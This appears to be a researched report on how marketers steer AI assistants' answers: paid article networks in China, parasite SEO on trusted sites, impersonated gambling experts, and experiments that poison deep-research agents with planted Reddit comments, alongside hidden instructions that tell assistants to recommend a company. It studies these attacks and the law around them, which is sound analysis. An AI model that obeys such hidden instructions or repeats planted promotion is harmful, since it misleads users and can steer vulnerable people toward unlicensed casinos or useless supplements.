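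The researchers chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so the shares don't apply to AI answers in general. They also queried ChatGPT through a programming interface that used versions of GPT-4o, so its 0 percent share may not hold for the current ChatGPT app.

In a second test, Tang and colleagues selected 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants about each client's product category. Across 334 answers, the client appeared in 52 percent and a leading brand outside the network appeared in 68 percent.

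With only 14 questions, the gap between clients and leaders is not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from clients trailing by 37 points to leading by 7. The comparison also lacks the most useful control, a similar small brand that hadn't bought placements. Without one, we can't tell how much the articles contributed to the little-known clients' 52 percent, since the clients might have appeared in 10 percent of answers without them, or in 50 percent.

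The researchers chose the leaders for this test in advance. In the earlier test of nine questions, they chose four of the leaders after a first round of answers, picking the outside brand that assistants had named most often, which gave the leaders an advantage. Across all nine questions, clients appeared in 43 percent of answers and leaders in about 64 percent. On six questions scored against leaders chosen beforehand, clients appeared in 44 percent and leaders in 53 percent.

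Answers to the nine questions named the client 59 percent of the time when they cited a page that mentioned it and 15 percent of the time otherwise. This is consistent with the placements working, but a brand with real customers and reviews would produce the same pattern.

Among the 14 clients, the number of placements in the previous year had no significant relation to how often answers named them. If placements caused naming, clients with more placements should generally be named more often. In a further test of 40 clients, the quarter with the fewest placements appeared in 11 of 30 answers, and the quarter with the most appeared in 13 of 30.

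The category did matter. Assistants named the client in at least 79 percent of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17 percent in four others, including cat food. Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Perhaps a few articles are enough in some categories, while no number is enough in others. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 20 articles on one platform got 128 citations and a single article got 24, so returns diminished rapidly. That comparison is rough, though, because the single article and the 20 articles were about different invented subjects.

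The network also published articles defending a stock-advisory client, but most AI answers still mentioned the client's regulatory penalty. It appeared in 19 of 25 answers about whether the client was reliable.

### What changed after the broadcast

The network stayed in business after the programme, and the number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade and that vendors had changed their sales language. Firms that used to offer to influence a model's answers now offered "source management" or more accurate "brand cognition".

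The articles' titles changed too. CCTV had used ranked lists as its main example, and titles with rankings fell from 50 percent of Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14 to 22 percent. Some of the fall in rankings may have come before the broadcast, since the comparison starts in December. Accounts also varied a lot. Of the 135 that were active both before and after, 81 used fewer rankings, but the median account changed little.

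The bicycle brand's campaign continued as before until the end of August, with rankings in 87 of 118 placements from March onwards. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 placements took other forms. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the client's "real" position in the market. Most of the accounts had already been promoting the brand.

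On 2 September, the Chinese internet regulator published a bulletin that called malicious GEO marketing a form of data poisoning. A few days later, the vendor replaced a format it had used for two years. The timing suggests that the vendor was reacting to the bulletin, but Tang and colleagues can't rule out that the client asked for something new.

### Ordinary products and missing casinos

Tang and colleagues classify 96 percent of the placements for smaller brands as ordinary commerce. Consumer goods account for 36 percent, health products for 17, finance for 14, and beauty and education for 13 each. Technology and marketing services make up most of the rest, at about 3 percent each, and there is no gambling category.

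Older search spam promoted a very different mix of things. The researchers compare their results with five earlier studies of illicit promotion in search results, in which gambling made up between 19 and 39 percent of what was promoted and ordinary commerce at most 22 percent. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different things, such as websites or keywords, but the contrast is too large for that to explain all of it.

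"Ordinary" here means not illicit. The clients include sellers of liver pills and anti-ageing supplements, lenders, a stock-advisory firm and at least one crypto business. Much of the network therefore promotes products for which a bad recommendation can cost someone their savings or delay medical treatment.

Casinos may still buy GEO. Gambling is illegal in mainland China, and Tang and colleagues studied articles on large Chinese platforms, which have good reason to remove casino advertising. The earlier studies looked at places such as hacked websites and junk domains, where no moderator would remove it. Tang and colleagues also started from a vendor with ordinary clients and followed the clients' names, which would tend to lead them to similar firms.

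The study shows that a business can add thousands of paid articles to the pages that assistants read, at a price small brands will pay. A casino affiliate in a country with more permissive platforms could buy the same service. But the network's share of citations can't be assumed to apply to gambling, especially since how often clients were named varied so much between exam preparation and cat food.

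### Campaigns outside China

The closest Western parallel involves peptides, short chains of amino acids that sellers promote for muscle growth and recovery. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that moderators of the Reddit forum r/biohackers blamed a flood of posts partly on companies trying to get their brands into AI answers. According to Shopifreaks' *Brands are spamming Reddit’s r/biohackers* (2026), the moderators moved to ban peptide posts.

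The report also describes RedRover, a company that promises on its home page that clients will "get cited by AI" through "AI agents that mass publish content". This shows that the service is sold in English, and the moderators saw the posts arrive. Neither source links a particular peptide seller to a contract, or a particular post to a ChatGPT answer, so the evidence is weaker than for the PedoSAT purchase.

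Makers of ordinary supplements get similar advice in public. In NutraIngredients' *NutraCast* (2026), a marketing expert recommends splitting content into short pieces that assistants can easily pick up, and building up repeated, recent mentions on sites such as Reddit and YouTube. A company could follow this advice honestly by getting real customers to review its products. The advice is evidence that the industry thinks about assistants, but not of any actual campaign.

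Gambling firms have many offers of help with appearing in AI answers. Wareham, in *Is ChatGPT recommending your brand?*, presents AI recommendations to casino brands as a way of "winning tomorrow's deposits", and Track360's *GEO & AEO for iGaming* explains to operators and affiliates how to get cited. *Algorithmic Trust and Compliance*, whose author works for the marketing firm Interamplify, advises licensed British operators to judge press coverage mainly by whether AI assistants retrieve and cite it, and to treat readership as secondary.

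Affiliates have started to act on such ideas. Gasior says in *CasinoHawks* that the affiliate site CasinoHawks responded to AI search by adding "compliance and trust modules" and expanding its digital public relations. In iGB Affiliate's *Is search dead?*, an SEO specialist recommends getting more links for Google and adds that brand mentions now "help fuel" mentions by AI. These sources are direct evidence that gambling marketers are considering AI assistants, but the most explicit advice is for licensed firms, and none of the sources shows an unlicensed casino paying for a mention.

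Investigators have documented deceptive casino promotion but have not shown that it was aimed at AI assistants. Evans (2026) reports in *UK gambling researchers impersonated to promote online casinos* that gambling websites used the identities of at least seven British researchers. The websites could just as well have done this to rank higher on Google or persuade human readers. Paulo Dimas, who runs a Portuguese AI research centre, told Peigné and Portocarrero that illegal operators flood the internet with billions of promotional pages to hijack search results, but he offered no evidence for the number.

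There doesn't seem to be even one known case like r/biohackers involving crypto affiliates outside China, possibly because nobody has looked. A researcher could order a harmless placement from a vendor that serves casinos or crypto exchanges and trace outward from the accounts involved, as Tang and colleagues did.

Some affiliates may also have thought they had little to gain from paying to influence AI answers. iGB Affiliate's *The game isn’t over* said that mainstream AI systems avoid direct recommendations on gambling. Investigate Europe's test showed otherwise, which gives affiliates who read the results a much stronger reason to contact a GEO vendor.

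## Promotion placed on forums and trusted websites

In the earlier made-up example, assistants cited the listicle in only 2.4 percent of answers, mainly because searches rarely found it. If the publisher puts the same listicle on an established website whose pages turn up in half of the searches, assistants cite it in 12 percent of answers (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3).

A familiar web address can also make an affiliate's page more convincing once an AI answer links to it. A reader who sees a link to a newspaper or a health service has less reason to suspect that a casino affiliate wrote the page.

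Promoters can use the reputation of a trusted website or person. On open platforms such as Reddit, anyone with an account can comment on a popular thread for free, and vendors post whole articles on Chinese content platforms in much the same way. Promoters can also pay a newspaper to let them run a commercial section of its site. On an ordinary casino site, they can put a real academic's name and photograph next to the reviews, possibly without the academic's knowledge.

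### Commercial sections and Google's rule against them

Search specialists call the practice "parasite SEO", and Google calls it site reputation abuse. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as third-party content placed on an established website mainly to borrow the site's ranking strength. The host earned that strength mostly with its own content (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe*, 2026), and the third party's pages rank higher there than they could by themselves. ITIF, a US technology think tank, gives the example of a reputable medical website that hosts a poor page promoting online casinos (*Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, 2026).

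Google introduced a policy against this in March 2024 and widened it that November, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026). It enforces the policy through manual actions, in which a human reviewer penalises a site. The penalty lowers the ranking of only the offending section. The owner gets a notice and can ask Google to reconsider.

Moving the pages to another folder or subdomain of the same site doesn't help. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that such a move may be treated as an attempt to get around the policy and lead to broader action. Moving the pages to a different established site does resolve the violation for the first host. A promoter who has deals with several newspapers could therefore keep moving the pages, although each new host presumably risks a penalty.

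Like a filter for black-hat SEO, the policy doesn't depend on whether a casino is licensed. A section of a website can break the rule even if it promotes only licensed casinos. An unlicensed casino's own website doesn't break it, because it doesn't rely on another site's ranking.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Publishers objected to the policy because they routinely earn money from affiliate reviews and sponsored sections, and one manual action could remove a section from search almost overnight. The Current reported that the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025. Other publishers' groups raised similar concerns.

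In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can use their power. The Commission was concerned that the policy affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided and without merit. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

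Google partly gave way on 28 August 2026. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that from 30 August, manual actions under this policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). They still apply everywhere else, including the UK. Google continues to issue them to European sites, so a newspaper's casino section can lose its place in search results for a reader in Belfast but keep it for one in Dublin.

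Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy. Google instead says it may separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks independently. If Google did this reliably, the promoter would gain nothing from the newspaper's reputation and the newspaper wouldn't suffer a penalty for carrying advertising, which seems a fair compromise. But Google says only that it "may" do this, and "over time" could mean that a new casino section benefits from the newspaper's reputation for months.

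The Commission says it will monitor the new policy to make sure it complies with the DMA. It had hoped to finish the investigation within 12 months, but that period ended in November 2026, apparently without a formal decision to close the case.

None of these announcements mentions third-party assistants. An assistant that gets its pages from Google presumably gets Google's rankings too, but which version may depend on where its servers appear to be, so a user in Athens could get results meant for Virginia. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions from Belfast and Dublin and checking whether the assistant retrieves sections that have a manual action against them. They would need a publisher's help to identify those sections, because Google sends the notices to the site's owner.

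### When the promoter takes over the whole site

Uebler and Graf (2026), in *„Webseiten kaufen, ausquetschen, veröden lassen“* (roughly, "buy websites, squeeze them dry, let them go to waste"), describe companies that buy trusted sites and flood them with illegal casino advertising. They begin with Ben Touati, who wrote about esports and gaming for the German edition of The Escapist until March 2026. In late May, he found five new articles on the site under his name that he had not written.

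At least one of the five was an esports story, about Greece's squad for a League of Legends tournament. Such an article doesn't promote a casino, but it could help the site keep looking like a working magazine, which makes its advertising valuable. It is also unclear how well Google's site reputation policy fits here, because if the site's owner publishes the casino pages, they are arguably no longer third-party content.

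Some sites change hands without a documented sale. In September 2026, SBC News (2026) found promotions for non-GamStop casinos throughout My Therappy, a website linked to Britain's National Health Service that had apparently published no official news since October 2020. The site appeared to have been neglected and then hijacked. Yang found that the former website of the Brexit Party, Reform UK's predecessor, had undergone a similar change and was promoting unregulated casinos by August 2025.

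A casino list on an NHS site could be especially harmful to people who have excluded themselves from gambling. An assistant that judges a source by its web address would trust the page, as a trusting reader would, but would be less likely to notice that it looks out of place. No one seems to have checked whether any assistant cited the My Therappy pages, so they show that such pages exist, but not whether they affect AI answers.

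### Experts who never wrote the reviews

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that 28 casino sites were using the names and photographs of British academics who study gambling harm. *Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026), on the affiliate site Gambling.com, says the sites used these identities to promote unlicensed operators to British players. It gives the number of academics as at least six, while Evans says at least seven.

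One of them was Heather Wardle, a professor at the University of Glasgow. According to Evans, the website 666 Casino showed her photograph with a fabricated biography calling her a casino reviewer. Wardle told the Guardian that she was saddened but not surprised.

Crediting casino reviews to researchers who study gambling harm can make the reviews seem credible because the researchers exist. Anyone who looks up Wardle finds a professor with publications on gambling, whereas a made-up reviewer leaves no trace outside the site. A reader could take that as confirmation that Wardle wrote the reviews, and an automated system that checks only whether the author exists could accept them too. A better check would be whether the university's page, or anything else the academic controls, mentions casino reviewing.

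The published accounts do not report any test of whether assistants retrieved these pages. If an assistant cited the false review of 666 Casino as a gambling researcher's work, users would find the error hard to spot because the researcher is a real expert.

Some crypto articles on trusted websites are credited to writers who may not exist. Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, reports that Entrepreneur, Forbes and CIO had published articles under these writers' names, and that two agencies named as employers denied employing them. The journalism magazine Press Gazette has now found more than eight finance writers it can't verify. This doesn't prove that the writers are invented, since a real person can use a pen name. If they are, the articles present false experts on well-known sites, and an AI assistant that treats Forbes as a reliable source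 would have no obvious reason to discount the author.

The same author name can appear on several sites. A "Daniel Reeves" introduced the casino lists on My Therappy, and SBC News found the name on other sites promoting illegal casinos, one of which called him a "Lead Casino Analyst". It couldn't establish whether these were all the same person. An assistant that treats what Reeves says on one site as support for what he says on another could be counting the same source twice.

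### Comments in threads that agents keep reading

Comments are free to post, and they are the only one of these forms of promotion that has been tested in a good experiment. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied research agents, which are assistants that run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The researchers found that the agents kept returning to the same few pages, so the extra searches diluted any single comment less than one might expect.

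In one test, three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered 176 questions on 11 topics, including dating apps, antivirus software, crypto investments and how to cancel a broadband contract. All three used Google's search results and had GPT-4o-mini write the reports. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages they retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

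To measure how far a promoter could exploit this, Zhang and colleagues simulated an edit to a page the agents often retrieved, without posting anything on the live web. When a search returned that page, their software added a short sentence to the excerpt before the agent received it; otherwise it changed nothing. The sentence promoted something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" alongside real restaurants and cited the altered Reddit page.

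These are the results with one altered page per topic:

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Naming | Naming when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the attacker's content 38 to 51 percent of the time. In the detailed results, that range is the rate at which reports named the invented product after the agent had received the altered page. Across all reports, the rate was 22 to 37 percent. That is still a lot for one sentence on one page, but the difference matters when comparing this experiment with a count of citations.

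Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it and named the product in about half of those cases. OmniThink was the hardest to influence, apparently because it keeps only the passages most similar to each section's subject and so drops some of the promotion. When the researchers altered every page that came up from a forum, OmniThink's exposure rose from 57 to 86 percent, but its naming rate fell from 21.7 to 20.0 percent.

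### How far the results apply to real threads

In some respects, the experiment made the promoter's task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers picked their target pages from logs of what the agents had retrieved, but only the company that runs a commercial assistant has such logs for it. They also assumed that the search engine's excerpt, usually only about 25 words, would include the promotional sentence. In a long thread, Google might well quote someone else's post.

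In a second test, Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption about excerpts and gave the agents full Reddit threads, with a longer promotional passage in an unfavourable position. They altered three pages per topic, and the passage made up at most 4 percent of the text the agents retrieved. Co-STORM still named the invented product in 18.8 percent of all reports, STORM in 30.7 percent and OmniThink in 18.3 percent. The effect was weaker for all three agents than in the first test, but it doesn't depend on the promotion dominating a short excerpt.

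Neither test allowed for moderators, who might delete the comment before a search engine indexes it. How long a planted comment lasts probably varies widely between communities. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Corsi and colleagues that Reddit communities with well-established rules do much more of their own moderation, while others regularly vote up doubtful material. They also mention an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undetected for over a decade.

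Old comments can affect AI answers too. Google's AI Overviews once included a suggestion to put glue in pizza sauce, taken from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. That joke wasn't promotional, but a promoter's comment might also sit in a thread for years before an assistant uses it.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new, and the experiment can't show whether a current model would be harder to fool. A stronger model might discount Sol Azteca because only one commenter mentions it, or it might accept the recommendation because often only locals mention good local restaurants.

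### Crypto was harder to promote

The systems named the invented entity much less often for crypto investments than for most other topics. After receiving the altered page, Co-STORM named it 30 percent of the time, OmniThink 22 percent and STORM never. For alternatives to a roadside assistance service, the figures were 67, 45 and 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar breakdown service fits easily into a discussion of the topic, whereas the model is less likely to accept a cryptocurrency nobody has heard of.

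That is plausible, but it rests on few reports. Each topic has 16 questions on average, and the agents received the altered page for only some of them. STORM's citation rate on crypto was 28.6 percent, or two in seven, so its naming rate of zero may be based on as few as seven reports. Even if its true naming rate were 35 percent, all seven reports would omit the name about one time in 20.

An invented cryptocurrency is also the hardest kind to promote, because it has no price history, news coverage or other mentions. A real but risky coin usually has all of these, and may have articles in well-known magazines by authors nobody can verify. The low rates are mildly reassuring about a single comment promoting an unknown coin, but they are weak evidence about a coin whose backers can pay for a whole campaign.

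### An invented supplement in one report out of ten

The main experiment included two supplement topics, muscle gain and weight loss, and the attack barely worked on either. The agents found few forum pages that came up for more than one question. On weight loss, no agent received an altered page. On muscle gain, only OmniThink received one, and the product did not appear in its output. The researchers suggest that health authorities' websites dominate the results for weight loss.

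After news outlets covered an early version of the paper, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already attempting this kind of promotion. Zhang and colleagues responded with a larger test on 460 questions adapted from posts in forums such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides. They kept only questions from people deciding whether to take a compound with little or no authoritative evidence that it works. The simulated comment was meant to get Co-STORM to recommend a compound that doesn't exist.

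Co-STORM received the altered text for 99 of the 460 questions, cited it for 97, and named the fake compound in 46 reports. The overall rate is the product of two steps:

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named | exposed) = 0.215 × 0.465 ≈ 0.10

Moderators can lower the first factor by removing half of the planted comments, and developers can lower the second by making the model more sceptical. Halving either factor would halve the result, to about 5 percent.

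The equation is this simple only because the compound is invented, so Co-STORM couldn't have learned its name anywhere else. For a real brand, there is another term:

P(named) = P(exposed) × P(named | exposed) + P(not exposed) × P(named | not exposed)

Suppose a real supplement appears in 5 percent of reports even when the agent does not see the planted comment. The second term then adds 0.785 × 0.05, or about 3.9 percentage points, bringing the total to roughly 14 percent. An auditor who attributed all 14 points to the comment would overstate its effect.

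The 10 percent figure does not show how often this happens to ordinary people asking about vitamins. The questions came from Reddit, so searches for them were probably more likely than usual to lead back to Reddit. The researchers also counted any report that contained the compound's name, which would include one that mentioned it as a warning. Still, people do ask these questions, and a search for an obscure peptide may find no fact sheet to use instead of the comment. The contrast with the weight-loss questions fits the data void explanation.

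The moderators' reports are the best evidence that some promoters have tried this outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues say that one supplement forum changed its moderation practices after recognising that it was a target, a case that resembles the flood of peptide posts on r/biohackers. These are only reports of attempts, and some of the posts may have been ordinary spam that moderators interpreted differently after reading about the paper.

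### Gemini cites forums far more often than OpenAI's agent

Zhang and colleagues did not test the attack on Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research because they would have had to post promotional text on the live web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they asked both products the same 176 questions and counted the sources cited in the reports. User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1 percent) and three of OpenAI's 748 (0.4 percent).

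Gemini cited user-generated content (UGC) more often than OpenAI's agent partly because it listed more sources, about 29 per report compared with four. The longer lists don't explain why UGC also made up a larger share of Gemini's citations. If OpenAI's agent had cited UGC at Gemini's rate, it would have done so about 90 times.

Gemini also cited 102 UGC pages in answers to more than one question on the same topic, including one YouTube video about cancelling broadband that it cited for 19 questions. A promoter who could add text to such a page might reach many users. How often Gemini would then name the promoted product is unknown, since the three open agents differed considerably even after exposure.

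The 0.4 percent figure applies to one OpenAI product, which ran on a version of the o4-mini model, and can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry analysis of over four billion citations, which found that Reddit was the most cited website across ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Perplexity. They also cite Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that 7 to 30 percent of the sources GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited in response to political questions were easy for outsiders to modify.

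OpenAI's agent may rarely retrieve forum pages, in which case a planted comment would seldom reach it. Or it may read forum pages but usually cite more reputable sources. A planted comment could then still put a supplement's name in the report, and the user would have no link to the thread it came from.

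## Where optimization becomes manipulation

Much of the promotion that reaches AI answers falls between clear manipulation, such as a planted comment recommending a non-existent supplement, and clearly legitimate editing, such as a shop rewriting its delivery page in shorter sentences. People who try to draw a line usually look at whether the page is false, whether someone hid a payment, what the publisher intended, or whether users come to harm. The choice of criterion matters because the same page can count as manipulation under one and not under another.

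Consider four examples:

- A kettle maker reorganises a truthful product page so that assistants can find the facts more easily.
- A publisher takes money to rank that kettle first, gets every fact right, and doesn't mention the payment.
- An affiliate accurately reviews Marlow Spins, the invented unlicensed casino, and says that it earns a commission.
- A marketing vendor publishes reviews of a wristband that doesn't exist.

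| Page | False? | Hidden payment? | Meant to influence AI answers? | Harmful to users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganised kettle page | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled paid ranking | No | Yes | Often | If a better kettle loses out |
| Disclosed casino review | No | No | Perhaps | Yes, for some users |
| Reviews of the invented wristband | Yes | Usually | Often | If anyone tries to buy it |

### Falsehood, payment, intent and harm

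Falsehood is the least controversial criterion, but only the wristband meets it. *Position* uses a similar criterion, calling optimization benign if the content stays truthful and verifiable, and malicious if it relies on invented statistics, fake endorsements or hidden instructions to the model. The paid kettle ranking would count as benign, although the paper treats undisclosed commercial influence as a separate risk. A ranking can mislead without saying anything false, because "best kettle" is an opinion and the reader doesn't know that someone paid for it.

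Defining manipulation as concealed payment covers the kettle ranking but excludes some obvious deceptions, such as the hot-dog championship, which nobody paid Germain to invent. It also excludes a seller who praises its own product on its own website, where readers can see who is speaking. If an assistant repeats that praise without saying where it came from, readers can no longer see that.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) say in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that optimization and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent. Their experiments show that this distinction is hard to apply. They rewrote ordinary web pages with seven GEO methods and labelled every rewritten page an attack. Two of the methods, the original GEO styles and AutoGEO, had been published by other researchers as ways to improve a page's visibility. A rewritten page doesn't show why someone rewrote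 it, so in practice the label depends on the method, and the kettle maker's reorganised page would also count as an attack.

Tang and colleagues had the same problem with their network of Chinese accounts. Their data show publishing behaviour but not intent, and they note that a brand may have paid for distribution without knowing how its agency would carry it out. The criterion is also ambiguous. If "intent" means wanting to appear in AI answers, it includes everyone who does GEO, honest or not. If it means wanting to deceive, an investigator usually has to infer it from a false claim or a hidden payment, and might as well look for those directly.

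Harm is the only criterion that the casino review clearly meets. But whether the review does harm depends on the reader. Someone who has excluded himself from gambling could lose his savings because of it, while a journalist could read it and be unaffected. Users can also be harmed when nobody has manipulated anything, as when assistants sent a Texan to a well-known betting market without mentioning the state's prohibition. Harm is a good reason to keep a casino out of an answer, but it doesn't show that someone manipulated the answer.

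### Is there a clean boundary?

Nestaas and colleagues, who tested hidden instructions on Bing Copilot, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate manipulation from ordinary optimization. Hidden instructions are clearly manipulation, but they found that models also favour text that closely matches the user's question. If people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", models are likely to recommend a shop that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones, even if the claim is false.

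It is hard to say which rule the shop has broken. In traditional SEO, matching a page to the words people search for is good practice. To penalise the shop, a search engine would have to decide whether the shop's claim is true, and do the same for every other page with confident wording. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that it is unclear where to set the boundary, and therefore what a full defence would mean.

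The best reply comes from Martinez, who proposes four conditions that a page must meet together:

- its facts and qualifications remain true after the rewrite
- readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references
- it informs the reader and contains no hidden commands for the model
- it discloses its commercial intent and doesn't invent faults in competitors

None of these depends on how much the page influences an answer or on the publisher's intent. (Li and colleagues cite Martinez for their claim about intent, but his conditions concern what the publisher does to the page.) Several also don't require judging whether a product is the best. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes a button with a hidden instruction that makes an assistant remember a company called Relecloud as the best cloud provider to recommend. Even if Relecloud deserved the praise, the button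 would still count as manipulation because it gives the assistant an order that the user can't see. Microsoft says it has observed many real attempts of this kind.

Martinez's conditions settle three of the four examples. The reorganised kettle page passes, the paid ranking fails for lack of disclosure, and the wristband reviews fail because nobody can verify a review of something that doesn't exist. They only partly settle the smartphone shop example. Anyone can check "cheapest" against other shops' prices, but "best" may be too vague to check.

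Nestaas and colleagues are right that no rule will separate optimization from manipulation on every page, but most of the unclear cases are vague praise. An assistant can decline to count a seller's opinion of its own product as evidence without accusing the seller of anything.

The disclosed review of Marlow Spins also passes all four conditions, which seems right because the review is honest about who pays for it. The problem is that the casino has no British licence, and calling the review manipulation would suggest that a better label could fix that.

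### The label stays on the page

Suppose the review opens with "We earn a commission if you sign up". An assistant reads it, tells the woman in Leeds that Marlow Spins pays out within an hour, and links to the review. The affiliate disclosed its interest, but unless she opens the link, she has read its advertising without seeing the disclosure.

Readers of an AI answer probably won't see an affiliate disclosure on the pages it cites. The US think tank FDD (2026) cites research which found that users click on the sources in an AI search summary about 1 percent of the time. The source may not carry a disclosure either. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a 2018 study which found that only about 10 percent of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest had one. If both figures applied to casino reviews, one reader in a thousand would see a disclosure. This is only a rough idea of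 the scale, because the 10 percent figure is old and comes from videos and pins.

AI companies do label the ads they sell themselves. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' published policies as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot put labelled ads below the answer, and Google could also show ads within AI Overviews in some markets. Perplexity said advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its product listings, and Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

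These promises cover deals between an advertiser and the assistant's provider. OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers can be true even if an answer repeats a ranking that a kettle maker bought from a publisher. A labelled ad below the answer may even make the answer look more neutral than it is.

Qiu and Mei recommend different remedies depending on who influences the answer: disclosure for ads sold by the provider, antitrust law for a provider that favours its own products, and platform security against outsiders who steer an assistant through its sources. The paid kettle ranking doesn't fit this scheme well. An outsider steered the assistant, but the ranking was paid for, so a reader would also benefit from disclosure.

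*Position* proposes that providers label the answer itself when a source that the model read, or one cited for a key claim, carries a clear commercial signal. Such signals include an affiliate code in a link and the "sponsored" tag that publishers can attach to paid links in a page's code. The paper considers the objections that labels could appear on so many answers that people ignore them, and that they could make readers distrust accurate information. In response, it recommends using only unambiguous signals, accepting that some advertising will go unlabelled, and testing different wordings on users.

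That would help with the Marlow Spins review, but it would also give publishers a reason to remove the signals. An honest affiliate that tags its links would get a label, but the unlabelled kettle ranking might escape one because it might have no links to tag. *Position* warns that publishers who hide their motives can already outperform those who advertise openly. The problem could get worse if more sellers pay for articles up front, because those articles need no tracking links.

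An assistant could at least include the disclosures already in its sources. If the review discloses a commission, the answer can mention it in the same sentence as the payout time. This would stop the assistant from removing the affiliate's disclosure, though it wouldn't expose hidden payments.

### Advertising and endorsement rules in China and the United States

China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable. Tang and colleagues report that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online content that promotes goods or services without an advertising label. They interpret the guide to mean that an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if every word is accurate, so the paid kettle ranking would break the rule. Enforcement has targeted individual vendors and articles. It is less clear whether a company such as Baidu would have to repeat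 the label if its assistant summarized a labelled article.

China requires labels on AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act has transparency rules for such content, according to *When AI Disclosure Backfires*. These labels tell readers that a machine wrote an answer, but not that a company such as a casino paid for one of its sources.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its Endorsement Guides, a reviewer who earns a commission must disclose it clearly if readers wouldn't expect it. The reviewer, the seller and any agency involved can all be liable. The FTC's rule against fake reviews, in effect since October 2024, is the obvious one to use against the wristband vendor. A disclosed affiliate review satisfies the guides on its own page, but they don't settle who is responsible when an assistant leaves the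 disclosure out of its answer.

TechFreedom (2026), a US think tank, told the FTC that product advice from an AI system may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest, just as unlabelled paid search results can be. It added that most AI answers are not commercial speech. Even the argument about hidden interests may not apply to affiliate spam, because an AI provider normally earns no commission when its assistant repeats an affiliate's ranking.

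On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' answers. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, says that the FTC focuses on politically motivated steering and asks companies to disclose the practice instead of banning it. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it deceived customers, and that a notice buried in the terms of service isn't enough. Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits are exempt.

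A provider that doesn't know its assistant is repeating a paid ranking would probably claim that exemption. The claim would be weaker if the provider knew that paid rankings regularly shaped the assistant's answers and still advertised those answers as unbiased.

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, a draft bill written in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026, would go further. It would require a notice, visible without scrolling, on AI output that contains an affiliate link or referral code, or that draws on retrieved sources "provided or funded by a third party under a commercial arrangement".

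The rule on links would miss many answers, because an assistant usually links to the listicle, which contains the tracking link. The rule on sources could be much broader. If "commercial arrangement" includes a deal between a casino and a publisher, the assistant's provider would have to find out who paid for the pages it retrieves. If the term covers only deals with the provider, the rule would miss most affiliate spam.

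### Gambling and platform law in Britain and the EU

British gambling law treats the Marlow Spins review more severely than the paid kettle ranking, because advertising an unlawful casino is a crime and disclosing the commission is no defence. Under the Gambling Act 2005, advertising includes anything a person does to encourage others to use gambling facilities.

The casino and the affiliate are the obvious targets for enforcement. An assistant that lists ten unlicensed casinos and praises their bonuses also seems to encourage gambling, but a court would have to decide whether its provider encouraged it when no employee chose the casinos. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

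The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 both ban businesses from paying for editorial content that promotes their products without disclosing the payment. The kettle maker therefore can't leave disclosure entirely to the publisher.

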